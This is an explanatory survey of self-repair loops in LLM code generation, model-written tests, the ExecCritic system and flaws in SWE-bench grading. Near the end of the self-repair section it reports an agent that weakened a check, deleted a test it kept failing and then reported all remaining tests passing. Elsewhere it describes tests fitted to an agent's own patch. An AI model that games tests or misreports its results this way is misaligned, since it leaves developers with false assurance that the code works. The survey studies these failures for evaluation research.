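Reflexion's headline comparison also gives the loop several attempts and GPT-4 only one. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing programs with generating new ones from scratch, allowing each method the same total number of programs, including first drafts and repairs. Both methods had access to the full set of tests and succeeded if any of their programs passed.

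The result depended on how attempts were divided between drafts and repairs. On 300 APPS problems, GPT-4 wrote ten drafts per problem and repaired each one once, for up to 20 programs. Its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh drafts. When it wrote two drafts and repaired each ten times, its success rate was only 0.97 times that of 22 fresh drafts. Starting with more drafts consistently helped, probably because one of them was more likely to be close to correct. Extra repairs of the same draft rarely helped enough to justify generating more programs.

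At the best settings, repair improved GPT-4's result on APPS by 8% relative to fresh drafts, and Code Llama's on HumanEval by 10%. With one repair per draft, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama mostly did no better on APPS than with fresh drafts. Olausson and colleagues could not find a simple rule for when repair would do better. Models repair programs more successfully on easy problems, but their fresh drafts are also more likely to be correct on those problems.

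The researchers suspected that the models were bad at explaining why their programs failed. They had a stronger model write the explanation while the weaker one still wrote the code, and this beat both ordinary self-repair and fresh drafts at every budget. They also recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 failing GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. The researchers judged 32 of 80 GPT-4 explanations inaccurate, compared with seven of 80 from the participants. The participants sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

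So a correct test result can show that the program gives the wrong answer for some input, but the model still has to work out why before it can repair the program. The experiment doesn't address whether a repaired program can be trusted, because it counts any program that passes the tests as correct.

### When the model's own tests are wrong

Olausson and colleagues used tests supplied with the problems. Users often have no such tests, so Chen, Tao and colleagues studied what happens when the model writes its own. Each of four models wrote ten tests per problem and then revised its programs for up to two rounds. In some runs the feedback was only that the program had failed, while in others it also included the input, the expected output and the actual output.

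Another method split the program into short blocks, ran it on the generated inputs and recorded the variables before and after each block. The model had to use this trace to find any errors, without seeing the expected output or whether the test had passed. Unlike Self-Debugging's traces, this one came from running the code.

The table gives scores on the larger HumanEval+ test suite after two rounds.

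| Model | First draft | Benchmark's tests, with details | Own tests, with details | Traces on own test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

All four models could repair programs when they had the benchmark's tests, but revising against their own tests made their programs worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost ten points, even though it wrote the best first drafts and was one of the two best test writers. It lost 2.4 points when told only whether its tests passed. More detailed feedback did more harm, presumably because a wrong expected output gives the model something specific to imitate.

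About 90% of the expected outputs GPT-4o wrote for its HumanEval tests were correct, but they were all correct for only 59% of the problems. On the rest, a correct program would fail at least one test, and the model revises after any failure. If the errors had fallen at random across ten tests per problem, only about a third of the test suites would have been free of them, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain problems. This is what one would expect if the model misunderstood those problems, in which case its program may contain the same misunderstanding and pass the incorrect tests.

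On HumanEval and MBPP, most of the programs that failed the generated tests were correct, because the models did well on those benchmarks. For example, 92% of GPT-4o's first drafts for HumanEval were correct. If the tests failed 40% of correct programs and 90% of wrong ones, 100 drafts would produce about 37 false failures and only seven genuine ones. On LiveCodeBench, a much harder collection of recent competition problems, 46% of GPT-4o's first drafts were correct, so the same tests would produce about 18 false failures and 49 genuine ones per 100 drafts. The more often a model is right, the more a pass can be trusted and the less a failure can.

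This fits the results on 450 LiveCodeBench problems. Using its own tests, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% with verdicts alone and to 48.0% with details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with both, falling from 55.8% to 49.3% with details. Most of its loss with verdicts came on easy problems, where more of its drafts were already correct.

Traces avoided the problem of wrong expected outputs. After two rounds, they raised all four models' LiveCodeBench scores, but by less than two points each. GPT-4o scored higher on that benchmark with verdicts from its own tests. On the MBPP version with extra tests, Llama's score fell by 1.6 points even with traces. The method may help a model improve its program, but it doesn't produce a test pass, so when the model stops revising, the user has only the model's judgement that the program is correct.

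### Results with newer models

Repair with reliable tests now seems to work for smaller models too. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts per problem. Every model improved on both HumanEval and MBPP, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 67.1% to 76.8% on HumanEval. Two rounds of repair produced most of the gain. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of HumanEval cases where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The loop used the benchmarks' own tests, though, so the paper's "pass@1" scores are open to Shinn and colleagues' objection.

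Arimbur also compared repair with drawing five fresh samples for four of the models. Repair did better for two, tied for one and did worse for the smallest. Arimbur concludes that repair uses far fewer tokens, such as 112,000 rather than 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. But repair stopped once a program passed, while the resampling figure apparently covers all five samples on every problem. If resampling had also stopped once a program passed, and had solved problems at a similar pace, it would have needed roughly 70,000 tokens. The comparison also used different sampling temperatures, so it doesn't overturn Olausson and colleagues' finding that the better method depends on the model and the task.

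Newer models still have trouble writing tests that help them repair a program. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, programs that passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests for a competition problem, and told them that each program contained a bug. On average, the models fixed 58.6% of the programs when they repaired them directly, but only 51.8% when they first wrote a test to expose the bug. They wrote one test and then made one repair, so the experiment doesn't show what a longer loop would achieve.

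The average combines two opposite effects. Repairs were at least as good as those guided by a test from elsewhere when the model's own test exposed the bug, but worse than repairs made with no test when it missed the bug. About 86% of the test inputs were valid, but only 61% of the tests exposed the bug. When a model found an input that exposed the bug, it almost always gave the right expected output. Wrong expected outputs caused most of the harm in the 2025 study, whereas the larger difficulty in VIBEPASS was finding an input on which the program fails. However, the two studies used different tasks, and the buggy programs in VIBEPASS had already passed some of the official tests.

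Finding an input that exposes the bug also matters for deciding when to accept a program, because the loop stops once all its tests pass, even if they miss the bug. When the models in VIBEPASS had to decide for themselves whether a program was buggy before writing a test, they identified and exposed the bug only half of the time.

Related failures appear outside short programming problems. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes generated tests that agree with the model's repair but contradict what the developers intended. An agent that can edit its tests can also make them pass without repairing anything. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent assigned to fix failing tests replaced a check that a value equals 5 with a check that it is truthy, which almost any non-zero value satisfies. It also deleted a test that it had repeatedly failed to fix, then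 reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed.

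## ExecCritic: separating the agent that tests from the agent that repairs

The loops in the previous section had testing built in, but an agent working in a repository usually decides for itself whether to write a test, and models differ widely in how often they do. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined runs of six models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. The models worked in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Its prompt recommends testing edge cases, but nothing requires it. The researchers counted new files whose names marked them as tests, such as those beginning with `test_`.

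| Model | Issues resolved | Issues with a new test file | Prints per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 issues but resolved nearly as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote them for 418. The three models that wrote tests for the most issues resolved the fewest, though they may just have been weaker. Models also wrote tests about as often when they failed to resolve an issue as when they succeeded. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, wrote tests for 97.5% of the issues it resolved and 97.8% of those it didn't.

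The last column compares two kinds of statement in these files. `assert result == expected` stops the program if the value is wrong, while `print(result)` only displays it. Prints outnumbered assertions about five to one overall, and most displayed a returned result, an intermediate value or an object's field. This output can help find a bug, but a file that contains only prints has no test oracle. It finishes without an error whatever values it displays, so a successful run shows little more than that the code didn't crash. The model has to read the output and judge whether it is right.

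Those were mostly working files, but the tests that agents submit to real projects also often lack strong checks. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, searched 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by five agents. Of these changes, 80.2% added no explicit check or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists. This figure overstates the problem, because a small change may be to a file that already has strong checks. Among newly created files, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The search matched text patterns, so a check could count as strong even if it compared a value with the wrong thing. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer agents may do better.

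### Asking for more tests, or fewer

Chen, Peng and colleagues also changed the prompts. They told GPT-5.2 to write at least one new test file per issue, and it did so on 466 issues where it previously hadn't. It resolved 359 issues under each prompt, but 27 went from unresolved to resolved and another 27 went the other way. Each prompt was run only once, so ordinary variation between runs could account for many of these changes. Gemini 3 Pro, given similar instructions, went from 371 resolved issues to 366.

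Two other models received the opposite instruction, not to write new test files. Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 304 issues instead of 317 and used 49% fewer input tokens. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner resolved 291 instead of 300 and used 33% fewer. None of the four changes was statistically significant, but for Kimi the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The experiment suggests that more test files of the usual kind don't help much. It does not show that an agent can do without testing, because the agents could still run the repository's existing tests or try out code on the command line.

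### Tests that record what the code does

A file with proper assertions can still have the wrong expected results. A model that writes a test after reading the code can take the expected result from the code, and the test then passes because it repeats what the program does. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, looked for this in 24 Java repositories. They paired correct and faulty code with correct and wrong assertions, in every combination, and asked four models whether each assertion was right. They also had the models write assertions. The models were more likely to capture what the code did than what its developers intended. They performed better when test names were descriptive and written by developers rather than generated by a tool, presumably because good names indicate what the developers intended.

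Those models are old, but a newer one has the same weakness. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Next, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before each pull request and the faulty code from after it, and had it write tests for the changed lines. They then ran each test on both the faulty code and the correct version.

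Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Most of the rest passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error, and the generated test required that call to raise an error.

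The setup encouraged such results, because Haiku had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the code it was given. An agent asked to test an issue's requirements might do better, but an agent trying to get its own patch to pass is in a similar position. A test that enforces a fault can do harm for a long time, because it will fail when a developer corrects the code. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the projects, and 83% to 91% of them still accepted the fault at the end.

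### One misreading in both the patch and the test

An agent can write a test that agrees with its code without copying from the code. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition fixes the function for non-empty lists, then tests it with one. The test passes and the agent reports that it has resolved the issue, but the bug remains. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, since it could overlook the empty list in all of them.

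The ExecCritic paper calls this a coupling of repair and validation. The patch, the evidence for it and the decision to stop all come from one run, so one misreading can affect all three. To illustrate the effect with the formula from the first section, suppose 60% of an agent's patches are correct, 20% contain a slip and 20% follow from a misreading of the issue. The agent's own tests pass every correct patch and catch 80% of the slips, but none of the misreadings, because the tests are based on the same misreading. Then 60% of the wrong patches pass, and a passing patch has a 71% chance of being correct.

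The benefit of having a separate agent write the tests depends on how often the two agents make the same mistake. If the second agent always shares the misreading, separating them gains nothing. If it shares the misreading half of the time and otherwise catches 80% of wrong patches, the chance rises to 79%. If it never shares the misreading, the chance is 88%.

### A test written first and then frozen

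ExecCritic gives testing and repair to separate agents. The test agent sees only the issue and the original code, never a patch. It submits a test, the exact command that runs it, and a short structured statement of the behaviour the test checks. The statement must cite evidence from the issue, the documentation or existing tests, and list other plausible readings the agent considered and rejected. The harness checks that the statement is complete but can't check whether it is correct.

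The harness then runs the test on a clean copy of the original code, where it must fail. The failure must come from the program's behaviour, such as a wrong result or an unexpected exception, and not from a missing dependency or a timeout. The agent gets up to five attempts to produce such a test. If none qualifies, the system skips the revision stage and submits the repair agent's first patch.

Requiring a test to fail on the original code eliminates tests that merely record what that code does, since they would pass. It does not establish that the expected result is right. For example, suppose an issue reports that the leap-year function, which only checks divisibility by four, gets century years wrong. A test asserting that 1900 is not a leap year correctly fails on the original function. But if the test agent wrongly treats all century years as non-leap years, it might instead write a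 test asserting that 2000 is not a leap year. That test also fails cleanly on the original function, so the harness accepts it, and every correct repair will then fail it.

Meanwhile, the repair agent writes its first patch from the issue and the original code. The harness applies the complete patch to a clean copy of the original code, then adds the test and runs it. If the test fails, the repair agent receives the output but not the test's source, although an error trace may reveal the line that failed. The agent can revise the patch up to five times, and the harness runs the same test each time. Because the agent cannot change the test, it cannot take the shortcut described in the previous section, where an agent weakened a check it couldn't satisfy.

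When a patch passes the generated test, work ends and the controller submits that patch. The delivered code is therefore the code that was tested, which is one of the conditions for certifying a program. But Tao and colleagues call the pass "a stopping condition, not a claim of official correctness". SWE-bench's held-out tests later determine whether the patch resolves the issue. The repair agent may also submit a patch that still fails if it concludes that the generated test is wrong. If no patch has passed after the fifth revision, the controller submits the latest version.

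### Three repairs

Issue 14765 in Django, a Python web framework, concerns the type of an argument called `real_apps`. The first patch checked the type only if the argument counted as true. Python treats an empty list as false, so an empty list skipped the check. An agent could easily repeat this omission in its own test. But the separate test expected an `AssertionError` for an empty list, and the patch failed. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the revised patch passed.

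In another Django issue, the code for combining conditions with "exclusive or" accepted a record only if exactly one condition was true, when it should have accepted any odd number. The first patch counted the true conditions correctly but called the same faulty branch again, so the program recursed until Python stopped it. The repair agent found the cause from the trace in the test output. The first patch also failed all six of the benchmark's tests for behaviour that should have stayed the same, so running the repository's existing tests would probably have exposed the problem without a new test.

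The third repair was in Sphinx, a documentation tool that split the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma and displayed garbled text. The repair agent first edited the wrong parser. The test output still showed the same garbled text, and after two rounds the agent found the right parser and fixed it. The patch passed both the generated test and the held-out tests. It still contained the useless edit to the first parser, because that edit made no test fail. The researchers chose the last two cases from successful repairs, so these cases illustrate how the feedback can work rather than how often it does.

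### Training the test agent

Both agents start from Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The researchers first trained the test agent on 5,000 transcripts from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a score that shapes its later behaviour. To score each test, they ran it on the original code, the project developers' reference fix, and up to eight other patches that they had labelled correct or wrong using held-out tests.

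To summarise the results on the labelled patches, they used balanced accuracy. With *s* and *f* again standing for the shares of correct and wrong patches that pass, this is

balanced accuracy = ½ (*s* + (1 − *f*))

Balanced accuracy gives correct and wrong patches equal weight, however many there are of each. Suppose two of the eight patches are correct, and a test rejects all eight because it requires the exact wording of an error message in the reference fix. Its ordinary accuracy is 75%, because it is right about the six wrong patches, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. A test so weak that all eight patches pass also has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

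| What the test does | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent finishes without a valid submission | −0.2 |
| It does not fail on the original code, or does not pass on the reference fix | 0 |
| It fails before the fix and passes after, with balanced accuracy below 80% | 0.2 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy from 80% to just under 100% | 0.5 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy of 100% | 1 |

The scheme therefore penalises both false passes and false fails. However, its labels are only as accurate as the held-out tests that produce them. If a generated test exposed a real error that those tests had missed, the scheme would treat the generated test as rejecting a correct patch and lower its reward. The reference fix and the labels are used only for training and later analysis, so the trained agent sees neither when it works on a new issue.

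Before training, Qwen wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix for 22.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues. Training on the transcripts raised this to 39.6%, and doubling their number to 10,000 brought no further gain. Reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, without this training. After training on Python alone, the agent succeeded on 66.7% of issues in Rust and 58.3% in C++, but only 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java.

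The repair agent was trained separately, with one of the real held-out tests as the frozen test. A patch received a reward of 0.2 if it passed that test but failed the full set, 1 if it passed everything after a revision, and 1.5 if it passed everything at the first attempt. The higher reward for a first-attempt pass discouraged the agent from submitting a careless draft and waiting for feedback.

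### What the tests did to the repairs

The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the repair agent resolved, averaged over three runs. In the first row, the agent gets no feedback from a separate test. In the last row, it gets feedback from the benchmark's own tests for the issue, which a real user would not have.

| Source of the frozen test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
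|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Benchmark's own tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained model lowered the result by about four points for both repair agents. The likely cause is false fails, as with the self-written tests in the previous section, since many of these tests would have rejected even the developers' own fix. Freezing the test makes this worse, because a wrong test stays wrong for all five rounds. Some other systems revise their tests during the repair, which can correct a bad test but, as Tao and colleagues point out, also changes the standard for acceptance.

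Better tests turned the loss into a gain. With both agents trained, the system resolved 72.6% of the issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent alone. Training the repair agent added 7.1 of those points by improving its first patches, which it wrote before seeing any test feedback, and feedback from the tests added the other 4.3. Even with the benchmark's own tests, the trained repair agent left more than a fifth of the issues unresolved.

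The full system also used more computation than the baseline to gain its 4.3 points, because it writes a test and makes revisions. The revisions were fairly short, averaging 13 more turns in the 120 runs that needed them. Extra revision alone clearly isn't enough, because revising against the untrained model's tests made the results worse. But generating several independent patches and choosing well among them might have worked just as well with the same amount of computation.

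The experiments also don't measure the effect of separation by itself. That would require a test in which a repair agent writes its own test, the test is frozen, and the agent gets the same five revisions. The closest comparison uses GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles. The model resolved 81.5% of the issues on its own and 85.7% with tests from a separate run of the same model, but the second figure again includes extra rounds.

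Separate runs can misread a task in the same way, as CodeT's separate samples can, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the leap-year case, if the repair agent also believes that no century year is a leap year, it will write a function that returns false for 2000. The frozen test will then pass, and the controller will submit the wrong patch. The results don't include the share of passing patches that were wrong, so they don't show how often this happens or how far a user could rely on a pass.

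A correct test can also cover too little of the issue. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its result only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the benchmark's tests raised it to 73.4%. ExecCritic prompts the testing agent to test one behaviour per issue. SWE-bench Pro has an average of 14 held-out test cases per issue that fail before the fix and pass after it, compared with three on SWE-bench Verified. A patch could pass ExecCritic's test and still fail most of those cases. Tao and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the small gain, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

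## SWE-bench: grading patches with tests the agent never sees

The share of issues that ExecCritic resolves depends on SWE-bench's held-out tests, which the projects' developers wrote. Most published figures for code agents in repositories depend on similar tests, so errors in the tests affect those figures.

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request that fixed a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it submits a patch. The grader applies the patch to the original code, adds the developers' tests and runs two groups of them. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether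 the patch breaks something else. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

One task comes from SymPy, an algebra library. A user reported that `Point2D(Integer(1), Integer(2))`, which normally creates the point (1, 2), failed inside `with evaluate(False)`, a setting that leaves expressions unsimplified. The error was "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary. A fail-to-pass test for this issue creates such a point under that setting and fails if an error occurs.

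In 2024, OpenAI hired software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, with three reviewers per task. The 500 tasks that passed review became SWE-bench Verified, the source of most of the figures in the previous sections.

This way of grading meets several of the conditions for a pass to certify a program. People who knew the project wrote the expected results, so a model that misreads the issue can't put its misreading into the tests. The developers' fix shows that at least one patch can pass. The agent never sees the tests, so it can't fit its patch to them. Anyone can rerun the grader on the same patch and should get the same verdict, apart from an occasional unstable test, so it is easy to compare hundreds of agents.

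### Why the tests are hidden

The practice of withholding tests comes from lessons researchers learned in earlier work on automated program repair. GenProg, a system from 2009, edited a faulty program at random, for example by deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere. It kept the variants that did better on the tests and continued editing them until one passed every test. In 2012 its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

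Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined those repairs in 2015 and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs. Many of the patches gave wrong output even on the test inputs, because some of the grading scripts checked only that the program exited normally. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. Such a patch can pass because removing the code that crashes also removes the crash, and the suite may have no test that needs the deleted code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

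In the same year, Edward Smith and colleagues studied small student-written programs with two independent test suites. They let repair tools use one suite, then ran the other on the patched programs. Many patches that passed the first suite failed the second, and some broke behaviour that the faulty original had got right. The researchers called this overfitting. SWE-bench likewise grades patches with tests that played no part in producing them.

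Hidden tests can still be too weak to catch mistakes. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which enlarged HumanEval's test suite about 80 times. A language model wrote some initial inputs, a program altered them into many more, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the enlarged suite, HumanEval+, so about 14% of its programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. The original tests had missed these mistakes even though GPT-4 had not revised its programs against either suite.

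### Wrong patches that pass

The agent CodeStory patched the SymPy issue by placing the check for imaginary coordinates behind `if evaluate:`. Under `evaluate(False)`, which turns off simplification, the check no longer runs, so the false error disappears and the patch passes SWE-bench's tests. But SymPy then accepts a point whose first coordinate is imaginary. SymPy's developers repaired the check instead. With simplification off, the function that extracts the imaginary part returned a value that Python treated as true for every number, so their fix tests explicitly whether that part is zero.

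Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used this example in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, a study of 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran every test file in each repository. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so it can miss a patch that breaks something tested in another file. They ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for trailing spaces, and reran the failing tests 20 times on the developers' fix to remove unstable ones.

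They then used differential testing to look for mistakes that no existing test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, gave a small language model the agent's patch and the developers' fix, and prompted it to write a test that would pass on one and fail on the other. PatchDiff kept only the tests that did so reliably. The table shows the share of passing patches that each step flagged.

| Agent | Issues resolved, according to SWE-bench | Passing patches that fail other developer tests | Passing patches that PatchDiff could tell from the developers' fix |
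|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 8.4% | 29.3% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 7.6% | 32.2% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 7.2% | 27.2% |

The patches in the middle column, 7.8% on average, are wrong by the projects' own standards, and running the remaining test files would have caught them. In one case, CodeStory changed how Django encodes session data, and a test in another file showed that the existing decoder could no longer read it.

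A difference from the developers' fix is weaker evidence, because two correct patches can treat an unusual input differently. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches that PatchDiff flagged. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the wrong patches, half resolved the issue but broke something else, as in the SymPy example, and six resolved it only partly. The researchers also complained of vague issue statements, which can make it impossible to tell which of two behaviours is right.

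Assuming that the 77 were typical, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which would lower the average resolution rate from about 58% to 52%. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. The true share could be anywhere between these figures, or somewhat higher, because PatchDiff won't have exposed every mistake. On these estimates, a patch from one of these agents that passed SWE-bench Verified had a 69% to 89% chance of being correct.

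In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests by having GPT-4o write additional tests for each issue. They ran these on the developers' fix and on patches from many agents, and reviewed by hand any test on which a patch and the fix behaved differently. In one task from seaborn, a plotting library, a function that fits a curve to x and y values had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both columns. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns ended up with different lengths, so it passed that test but failed when only x had a missing value. If x and y had the same number of missing values in different rows, the patch would presumably pair the wrong values without raising an error.

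The new tests revealed 36 tasks with inadequate original tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, another subset. Among passing patches, 15.7% were wrong in the 26 Verified tasks and 28.4% in the 23 Lite tasks. These rates cover only tasks where the researchers had already found a gap in the tests, so they can't be compared with the 11% for Verified as a whole.

Yu and colleagues also found faults in the software that reads the test results. It extracts each test's name and outcome from the printed log, and it misread entries that covered two lines. For one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. After correcting these faults and adding the new tests, they found that 345 patches SWE-bench had marked as passing were wrong. About a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard changed rank, as did 41% of those on Lite.

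### Security patches that only stop the crash

Security bugs often come with a proof of concept, which is an input or a short program that triggers the fault. Many benchmarks for security patches check only that the proof of concept no longer crashes the program and that the existing tests still pass. GenProg's patches that deleted code could have passed such a check.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much such a check misses. They collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they ran the proof of concept ten times, then the project's existing tests, then the tests the developers added with their own fix. The table shows the share of the 112 bugs for which each model's patch passed.

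| Model | Crash stops | Existing tests pass | Developers' new tests pass | Crash-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 wrote patches that stopped the crash for 101 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' new tests. Almost every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests revealed few of the failures.

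Le and colleagues illustrate the gap with a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which crashed on `range(9.9, [])`. The developers corrected the condition that decides how to treat arguments of different types. A more defensive patch could raise an error at the point of the crash whenever either argument is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a legitimate call in which PHP converts the string to a number. The developers' new test includes this call.

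A correct patch can fail a developer's test, because the test may also require details that don't matter. Le and colleagues confirmed that the developers' own fix passes each test, but other correct fixes might still fail. The 32.7% is therefore better read as the share of patches that failed a stricter check, some of which may be correct.

The study also tests what happens when an agent can see part of the grading. On 62 Go bugs, Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash for 43 when it had only a description of the bug, and for 59 when it also had the proof of concept, the program that triggers the bug. The number of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Stopping the crash therefore became a weaker sign of a good patch, since about 49% of the crash-stopping patches failed the developers' tests with the proof of concept, compared with about 40% without it. For the C and C++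 bugs, where the proof of concept was mostly an unreadable block of data, it made no difference to either result.

Newer agents come close to a perfect score when the check is a single proof of concept. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a benchmark of C and C++ vulnerabilities. The paper warns that some of these patches may only suppress the crash the agent was shown, and others may be developers' patches the model remembered from training.

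### Correct patches that fail

Hidden tests can also be too demanding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the issue description for 59.4% of them.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforced one particular way of writing the fix. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type hints in its diagrams. The developers put part of their solution in a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, and their test file imports that function by name. A patch that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails before any test has run.

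Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. For example, a SymPy pull request had fixed three problems in one function, but the benchmark's description covered only the third. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct patches are bound to be common among those. For the whole benchmark, 16% is the better figure, though it is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 tasks.

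In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written eight months earlier for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%. They checked by hand 40 of the 85 issues that none of five leading agents had solved, and found 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 implied that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid, and extending it to issues that only one or two agents had solved raised the estimate to 10%. OpenAI's reviewers examined more hard tasks and found flaws in 59% of them, compared with Brand and Denain's 35%. Both estimates depend on what the reviewers counted as a flaw. Brand and Denain considered their standard strict and thought a looser one would put the rate near 5%. By September 2026, Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified rated the benchmark "Flawed".

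An agent can pass an unfair test if its model's training data included what the test requires. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce developers' fixes or details of the task text, in some cases from little more than the task's number. So even when the tests are hidden from the agent, the model may have been trained on the patch they were written for.

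OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated screen that flagged 286 of the tasks. Reviewers working with AI agents then judged 200 to be broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

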